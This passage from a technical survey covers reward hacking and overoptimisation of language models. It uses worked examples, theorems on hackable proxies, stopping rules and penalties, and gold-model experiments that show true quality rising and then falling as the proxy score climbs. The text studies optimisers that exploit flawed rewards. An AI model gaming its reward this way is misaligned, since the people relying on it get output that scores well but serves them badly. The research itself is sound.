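The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score on which the bad output gets full marks. Under the reference policy its correlation with true value is still 0.88, because the bad output appears only once in fifty samples. Gans gives the starting average of 0.743 and the limit of 0.4, and the exponential formula fills in the rest:

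| β | P(good) | P(fair) | P(bad) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of outputs shows why the curve turns. Each pair's term is the product of its two probabilities, its difference in true value and its difference in proxy reward. The two differences multiply to +0.042 for good and fair, −0.010 for good and bad, and −0.032 for fair and bad. At the start, the probabilities of good and fair multiply to 0.24, compared with about 0.01 for either pair that includes bad, so the positive term dominates.

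But optimisation uses up this source of improvement. The fair output's probability relative to the good one falls by a factor of exp(0.14β), so by β = 30 hardly any of it is left to replace. The bad output's probability relative to the good one grows more slowly, by a factor of exp(0.02β), but it keeps growing. The covariance reaches zero near β = 28.6, where true value peaks at 0.862, and beyond about β = 121 the model is worse than the reference policy. Between β = 30 and β = 200, the average proxy reward rises by only 0.014 while true value falls by 0.31.

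Best-of-n reaches the bad output sooner because it returns that output whenever it appears among the n draws, even though it beats the good output by only 0.02 on the proxy. True value peaks at 0.844 when n = 4 and is below the reference policy's from n = 19 onwards.

The sign of the covariance depends on the reference policy as well as the proxy. If the reference policy had produced the three outputs equally often, with the same proxy rewards and true values, the covariance would have been zero at β = 0 and negative at every positive β.

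Nothing can go wrong if the proxy ranks the outputs correctly, as the half-scale proxy in the previous section did. The covariance then can't be negative under any distribution of outputs, even if the proxy misjudges every gap between them. (This is Chebyshev's covariance inequality, which Gans uses to show that optimisation helps when the reward is correct.)

### Two rewards that never conflict

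In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a stronger kind of safety, one that doesn't depend on the optimiser. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase one reward while decreasing the other. If no such switch exists, any change of policy that improves the proxy leaves true value at least as high.

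They prove that this almost never happens in a finite environment when the set of policies has some volume, as does the set of all policies that give every action a positive probability. If two rewards never conflict on such a set, and neither is the same for every policy in it, then they rank all its policies identically.

Gans's example shows the idea of the proof. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always good", "always fair" and "always bad". Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so policies with equal reward lie on straight parallel lines. If the lines for the proxy run at a different angle from the lines for true value, they cross at every point inside the triangle, and some small change to the policy there raises one reward and lowers the other. This is impossible only if the lines are parallel and both rewards increase in the same direction. It doesn't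 help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also cover some area of the triangle, which leaves room for such a change.

A set of policies without volume can avoid conflict between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Its proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy and the true reward never rank two choices in opposite orders. If it can randomise, they sometimes do. A 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, and otherwise nothing, is worth 1.8 to the owner but scores 0.9 on the proxy, whereas always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1. Language models sample their outputs, so they fall under the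 randomised case.

This is a worst-case result over all pairs of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce. As β rises, the exponential formula traces only a curve through the triangle, and a curve has no volume. Suppose three outputs have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true values of 0, 1 and 4. The proxy is hackable because switching from a 55:45 mixture of the lowest and highest outputs to always giving the middle one raises the expected proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the expected true value from 1.8 to 1. Yet the proxy ranks the outputs correctly, so increasing β always raises the expected true value.

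Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow. Their result does imply that a reward for a narrow task must conflict somewhere with a reward that covers everything people care about, so specifying only the task can't guarantee safety. It doesn't establish how often an optimiser will run into that conflict.

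### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that the world has several attributes and that a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and the optimiser maximises it.

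Suppose also that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility above any given level is compact.) Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising *any* incomplete proxy to the end drives the person's utility to that level or below it, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

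The proof starts from a feasible state with the highest proxy reward among those with acceptable utility, which exists by compactness. Reducing an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one raises the proxy, so the new state can't have acceptable utility. The states with the highest proxy rewards therefore all lie outside the acceptable set, and an optimiser has to leave that set to reach them.

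Their illustration is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system starts at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Raising revenue to 3.46 reaches the limit and lifts utility to 19.5 without lowering any other attribute. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero, which reduces utility to 14.1.

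If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the damage in this example stops at 3.9 below the start. Under the theorem, the loss is unlimited only if attributes can become arbitrarily bad and the optimiser has no KL penalty and can reach every feasible state. The attributes must also compete for resources. Brevity and thoroughness compete within an answer, but truthfulness and politeness usually don't, so a proxy that omitted politeness needn't make a model rude. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable form of diminishing returns to every attribute is enough to create this competition. Where the assumptions hold, every incomplete proxy causes the harm.

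The same model suggests two remedies. If the optimiser must hold the omitted attributes fixed, the value of a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the person's true utility does. The person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that counts whichever attributes currently matter most. Regular replacement isn't enough in the worst case, because an optimiser could do any amount of damage between two updates. It is guaranteed to work only if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates.

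### The geometry of the turn and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true value tends to rise before it falls. It considers finite environments in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and represents each policy as a point given by how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is an arrow. A policy's average reward depends only on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. For a single prompt with three outputs, the shape is the triangle described above.

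An optimiser moves roughly in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If that arrow is less than 90° from the true reward's arrow, true reward rises too. Eventually the optimiser hits a face and can only slide along it, following the part of the proxy's direction that the face still allows. That part may point away from the true reward's arrow, in which case true reward falls. Gans's example follows this pattern, with the path heading first for the "always good" corner and then along the edge from there to "always bad".

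This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the two arrows is at most θ, so that the true arrow lies somewhere in a cone around the proxy's. A step raises every reward in the cone only if it is within 90° − θ of the proxy's arrow, which means the proxy gained per unit of distance must exceed sin θ times the maximum rate. With θ = 30°, the optimiser should stop once its rate of gain has dropped to half the maximum. Steps become less efficient as optimisation continues, so the rate does not recover after that point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no other stopping point on the path does better for the worst reward in the cone.

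The rule prevented every drop in their experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any candidate reward would fall, even if all the others would still rise. If the developer's bound on θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Gans's example shows how strict a bound on the angle can be. Its two arrows, measured within the plane of the triangle, are at exactly 90°, so no step is guaranteed to help. Yet moderate optimisation from the actual reference policy does help. The angle weights all outputs equally, while the correlation of 0.88 weights them by their probability under the reference policy, which is small for the bad output.

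Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often true reward rises and then falls. They generated gridworlds, trees and random environments, and built proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. Unlike the stopping theorem, this figure describes typical behaviour, but only for randomly generated errors. A reward model's errors come from human raters and from features such as length, so the percentage doesn't carry over to language models.

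### Rare, very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not protect against proxies that are usually accurate but occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. The paper models the proxy reward as r = U + X, where U is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

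If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, a policy can raise the total probability of outputs that score above a very high threshold t to 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those outputs increased.

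With a tail of 1/t³ and a threshold of 1,000, increasing the share of outputs above the threshold from one in a billion to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is 0.0003. With the light tail e^(−t), it is about 10 at both thresholds, so raising the threshold does not reduce it.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can't have raised it noticeably. A heavy-tailed proxy reward can thus grow without limit while average true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the name is a little misleading because the theorem shows wasted optimisation rather than harm. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together.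 A real language model's rewards are bounded, so they can't literally be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues apply the theorem to rewards that look heavy-tailed over their actual range.

Their positive result concerns light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, then average true value also grows without limit as β increases. The appendix's proof ends by assuming the limit it sets out to establish, but a direct argument works. The exponential formula multiplies each output's probability by exp(βU + βX), which is exp(βU) times exp(βX). With U and X independent, the second factor cancels when one asks how U is distributed. True value therefore behaves exactly as if the proxy had no error at all, as long as the averages involved stay finite. (This requires tails somewhat thinner than exponential ones.)

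That argument depends entirely on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other outputs get no error. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value among outputs above a proxy threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because outputs near the top of the middle range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, because average true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

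Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open ones built on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 answers from a chat model. Its scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but they give more weight to the chat model's answers because those are more realistic. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that, 1% of the time, output the best sequence they found would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, far less than ordinary optimisation gains at the same divergence. These results are consistent with light tails but don't rule out heavy ones, because the search covered a tiny part of the space and the models are small by current standards.

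*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true value falls under strong optimisation, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true value, in that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to have features people dislike. The rewards in Gans's example are also bounded, and the damage comes from the large spurious score on the worst output.

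#### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between useless and harmful optimisation also depends on tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended it to errors that aren't independent of the goal, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise the results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. The results concern the correlation between proxy and goal among only the candidates with the highest proxy rewards, say the top 1%, then the top 0.1%, and so on.

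In the benign form, the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so extreme proxy rewards come mainly from extreme true values and optimisation stays useful. In the weak form, the correlation falls towards zero as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, and further selection achieves nothing. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and the average true value of the selected group falls, possibly without limit.

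These results concern typical error, because they compute the average effect of selection over a whole distribution of errors. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their reasons are that nobody can write down the true goal, so the error's tail is unknown, and that errors can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves open. They conclude that developers need to set a limit on optimisation in advance. Caution about an unknown tail is reasonable, but not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. The few existing measurements tend to suggest that it isn't, at least for reward models.

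### Chi-squared penalties and data coverage

The negative results don't rule out guarantees for imperfect but decent proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, objects that Skalse and colleagues' standard admits only proxies equivalent to the true reward. It argues that a usable definition of reward hacking has to separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Under its definition, as adopted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with true reward under the reference policy, and hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Gans's proxy is both, since it starts with a correlation of 0.88 and ends at 0.4.

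As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to reference probability, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that has become fifty times likelier counts as 3.9 in the first average and 50 in the second.

That difference is enough for a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure changes in average proxy reward and average true value in units of their standard deviations there. Then, for any policy,

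$$\Delta U \;\ge\; \rho\,\Delta r \;-\; \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

To prove it, split true value into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes ρΔr. The remainder may move in the wrong direction, but by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality no quantity's average can move by more than its standard deviation times the square root of χ². For Gans's example this gives:

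| β | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.802 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 2.89 | 0.758 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 23.0 | 0.544 | 0.555 |

The guarantee depends only on the correlation and the two policies, and it holds for the worst error compatible with them. KL divergence cannot replace χ² divergence in this guarantee. Between β = 100 and β = 200, as the policy shifts to the bad output, the KL divergence grows by a factor of 2.5 and the χ² divergence by a factor of 8.

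If a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that is linear in the proxy reward rather than exponential. As long as no output's factor has reached zero, the gain in true value equals the pressure times the covariance between proxy reward and true value under the reference policy, so a positive initial correlation ensures improvement. In the example, true value rises linearly to 0.878, a higher peak than under the KL penalty, where the fair output's probability reaches zero. The bad output then gains probability and true value declines, as before, but slowly. If the pressure is scaled to match β when both are small, the model becomes worse than the reference policy at a pressure of about 715, compared with 121 under the KL penalty.

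So far the reference policy has supplied the outputs and the correlation has been known. With a reward model fitted to data, the corresponding requirement is data coverage. Suppose the comparisons come from the reference policy's outputs and the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on them, once the arbitrary constant has its best value. By the same inequality, its average error on another policy's outputs is at most

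$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

A learner can subtract this amount from the fitted reward and choose the policy with the best result. The chosen policy's true value then falls short of any rival's by at most twice the amount subtracted for that rival. The data need to cover the good policy that one hopes to match, but not everything an optimiser could produce, because the penalty keeps the learner away from regions where the reward model might be wrong. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimisation applies the same kind of penalty within a method similar to DPO.

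This protection has a drawback when excellent answers are rare. If the reference policy gives such an answer once in a million samples, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference policy and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The guarantee for matching that policy is therefore useless unless ε is tiny. The penalty also can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare hack if the data contain no examples of either.

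### Four possible curves

A rise and then a fall in true value is only one possible result of pushing harder on an imperfect proxy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which analysed methods that select among sampled answers, such as best-of-n. Under stated conditions, it found four possible shapes for true value as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (which it calls hacking), immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

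Small changes to Gans's example produce all four under the exponential formula, and best-of-n gives the same shapes:

| Change to the example | β = 0 | β = 30 | β = 100 | β = 200 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward of the bad output corrected to 0.40 | 0.743 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.900 | Steady improvement |
| None | 0.743 | 0.862 | 0.784 | 0.555 | Improvement, then decline |
| All three outputs equally likely at the start | 0.633 | 0.577 | 0.460 | 0.409 | Immediate decline |
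| True values changed to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.216 | 0.445 | Decline, then improvement |

The shape of the curve depends on the sign of the covariance at the start and on whether that sign later changes. In the last row, the proxy wrongly ranks the worst output above the middling one, and both are common, so light optimisation lowers true value. But the proxy correctly ranks the rare third output highest, so strong optimisation eventually selects it and raises true value. Stopping when true value first fell would miss this later gain. With more than three outputs, the covariance can change sign several times, and the curve under the exponential formula can change direction several times.

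The rest of a curve may be hard to predict from its early part. At β = 10, true value is 0.839 with the corrected proxy and 0.824 with the original, a difference that a noisy evaluation could easily miss. With further optimisation, true value rises to 0.9 with the corrected proxy but falls to 0.4 with the original.

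## How true quality changes under stronger optimisation: experiments with a simulated judge

In theory, true quality can follow almost any curve as optimisation against an imperfect proxy increases, so researchers have to measure which curve reward models produce in practice. This requires assessing the true quality of many outputs at many levels of optimisation, and human judgements are expensive at that scale. Most measurements therefore come from experiments that use another model's scores in place of human judgements.

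### The gold-model design

The historical starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. Their design has four steps:

1. Take a large reward model and declare its score to be the truth. This is the gold model.
2. Sample pairs of answers from a language model and let the gold model choose the better one in each pair.
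3. Train smaller reward models on these choices. They are the proxies.
4. Optimise the language model against one proxy, and score its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

The experimenters can then measure true value, as they have defined it, at every stage of optimisation just by running a model.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models on human choices. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with 10% held out for testing. It always picked the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters. The reported gold scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 for the reference policy and a variance of 1, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation better than the reference policy's average answer.

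Gao and colleagues optimised either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so the model drifted further from the reference policy with every training step.

### The fitted curves

With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues looked for formulas that describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and settled on

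$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for optimisation strength here.) In both formulas, $a$ determines the early gains, and $b$ determines the losses as distance increases.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and has a height of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and has a height of $b e^{a/b - 1}$. The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the following table uses plausible round numbers, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

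| $d$ | KL divergence | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | out of reach | – | 1.24 |

With these coefficients, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4 for best-of-n, when it chooses among about 147 samples, and at 55 for reinforcement learning. I chose the coefficients to reproduce two findings of the experiments: reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and its peak is higher.

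Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. Neither this formula nor the one for reinforcement learning can be right far outside the data, because both send the gold score to minus infinity, which is impossible when a model has finitely many possible answers. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at the start, a flaw that Gao and colleagues point out. The alternatives they tried without this flaw fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.

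Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy couldn't have caused the fall in true quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy fails on answers unlike those it was trained on.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. With the language model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the curves using the same $a$ for every proxy size.

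A smaller $b$ moves the best stopping point later in both formulas, but by much more in reinforcement learning. Halving $b$ in the best-of-n example doubles the height of the peak and moves it from a KL divergence of 4 to 16. In the reinforcement-learning example, lowering $b$ by only a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, moves the peak from 55 to about 400, because the peak's position depends exponentially on $1/b$. A developer who estimated $b$ slightly wrongly would therefore stop far from the peak. The reinforcement-learning formula summarises finished runs well, but I wouldn't use it to plan one without checking the model's outputs along the way.

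Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data was no substitute for adding new data. A proxy trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.684, while one trained for a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons had 0.655.

The 6-billion-parameter language model's gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter model's, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same for both. This is somewhat surprising, because a stronger model could plausibly find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by today's standards.

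In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score. A penalised run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised one but stopped at an earlier point on it, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far the model moves in each update, which slows its drift from the starting model even without an explicit penalty.

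### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO and its relatives still overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons but different loss functions, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint.

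This experiment used 92,000 human comparisons for training and, instead of a gold model's score, measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, for all three methods. With a loose constraint, most of the largest models were at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

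The language model's size mattered here, unlike in the 2022 experiments. The smallest model drifted furthest and its quality began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In these methods, however, the language model also acts as the reward model, so the result resembles the earlier finding about larger proxies.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the fit isn't evidence for the logarithm in particular. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neighbouring points on a curve may differ only by chance. The evidence for the decline is that it recurs across methods and model sizes.

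A model trained with DPO can overoptimise even though DPO never computes an explicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two choices between answers 1 and 2, one in each direction. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. A model that gives them 49% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on answer 3, which no rater saw. Real data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so a lot of probability can move to unseen ones without changing the loss. Reward models have the same problem with data coverage, but here it occurs in the language model itself.

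The usual training statistics did not predict the decline in win rate. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied reward predicted held-out choices had no discernible relation to its win rate. A version of DPO that penalises answer length changed the shape of the curve, but the win rate still fell at high KL divergence.

People provided the labels but GPT-4 gave the verdicts, so some of the fall could come from summaries that the human raters would have liked and GPT-4 did not. The experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of quality.

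### Ensembles of reward models

Proxies trained with different random seeds may make different errors on unfamiliar answers. An ensemble uses disagreement between their scores as a warning of such errors. One conservative rule is to take the lowest score from any member.

Suppose three proxies score a good answer at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.63, and a flashy but bad one at 0.64, 0.45 and 0.52. Selecting by the first proxy alone would pick the bad answer. Under the lowest-score rule, the good answer wins by 0.60 to 0.45. But if the raters overrated flashy answers, all three proxies could learn the same bias and score the bad answer at 0.64, 0.66 and 0.65. The bad answer would then win by 0.64 to 0.60, and adding a hundred more proxies trained on the same choices wouldn't help.

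Experimental results are consistent with both halves of the example. In tests using the gold-model design, conservative ensembles reduced overoptimisation and improved gold scores, both with clean labels and with 25% label noise. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble corrects errors that arise by chance in training, but not misspecification that all its members inherit from the data.

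Conservatism also has a drawback, as it can reject the better answer. An excellent answer that the proxies score at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 would lose to the ordinary good one, because its lowest score is 0.50.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues found that the curves varied regularly with the size of the proxy, but less regularly with the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to clarify the effect of data by asking how much KL divergence a developer should allow when the proxy has learned from M comparisons, and how much true value this can produce.

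Their answer starts from a simplified world. There are many possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The developer sees the outcomes of M comparisons and may then depart from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards, with an average KL divergence of at most K. Whatever the method, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

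$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. Moving a distance K away from a policy that picks blindly can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This bound explains the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold score rises roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The data term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M of them, and about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. All others look average to the developer. The best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the mean, so choosing well can raise the reward by at most about that much.

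Suppose that one response in a hundred is relevant to a prompt, and measure gains in standard deviations:

| Comparisons (M) | KL divergence beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 2.3 units to it. The last tenfold increase in the table raises the largest possible gain by only a sixth.

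Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. But for the last row, the guaranteed gain stops growing at a KL divergence of about 2.0, well short of 8.7. The theory therefore shows how the budget should grow with data but not how large it should be, and developers cannot look up the value of p.

#### A plateau in the theory, a fall in the experiments

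Overoptimisation never occurs in Aouad and colleagues' model, although they warn that a budget that grows faster than the logarithm of the data risks it. Their proxy is the average gold reward given all the information in the comparisons, so any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. A larger budget lets the optimiser reach a proxy reward at least as high as before, so the expected gold reward can level off but can't fall.

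In the 2022 curves, limited data explain why the gains run out, but the decline also requires a proxy that scores unfamiliar answers highly instead of treating them as average. Conservative ensembles therefore try to estimate the proxy's uncertainty better, which could make true quality level off instead of falling, without any new comparisons.

#### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the gold-model design. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Meta's Llama, and the proxies were Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding all 300 pairs for a prompt at a time.

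The evaluation used 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 new prompts. Two optimisation methods were applied separately: best-of-n and reweighting the sampled answers with the exponential formula. The result recorded for each proxy was the highest average gold gain at any strength of optimisation.

That peak followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a formula with two free coefficients explained 99.2% of the variation across ten proxies. The same kind of formula explained 80.3% with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% with $M$. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fit with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

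These results show convincingly that returns to data diminish fast, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and slightly more than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ once the labels were noisy. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When made to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, however, the square root fit the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

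The experiment also departs from the theory in two ways. In the simplified world, the developer learns only about responses that appear in a comparison. Here every test prompt was new, so a reward model that couldn't generalise would have gained nothing. The theory represents generalisation with the fraction p but doesn't explain where it comes from. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed, but the trend still held.

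The main practical change to the earlier account is that the KL limit should rise as a developer collects more comparisons, though only slightly. However, Aouad and colleagues chose the best optimisation strength using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They also trained no language model by reinforcement learning, and best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8. A limit that suits best-of-n may be far too tight for PPO, which uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

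### KL divergence as a measure of strength

Reinforcement learning uses so much KL divergence because KL counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not the change affects the reward. For example, a model that switches from British to American spelling moves away from the reference policy without getting better or worse. Best-of-n avoids such changes because it only selects among the reference policy's own answers by score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for the two methods were much more alike. They conclude that KL divergence can measure optimisation within one method but should not be used to compare methods.

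A legal-reasoning study seems to show an even greater weakness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and saved three checkpoints in the first tenth of the run:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

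The model lost a third of its correct answers while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, which is almost no optimisation on the scale of the best-of-n experiments.

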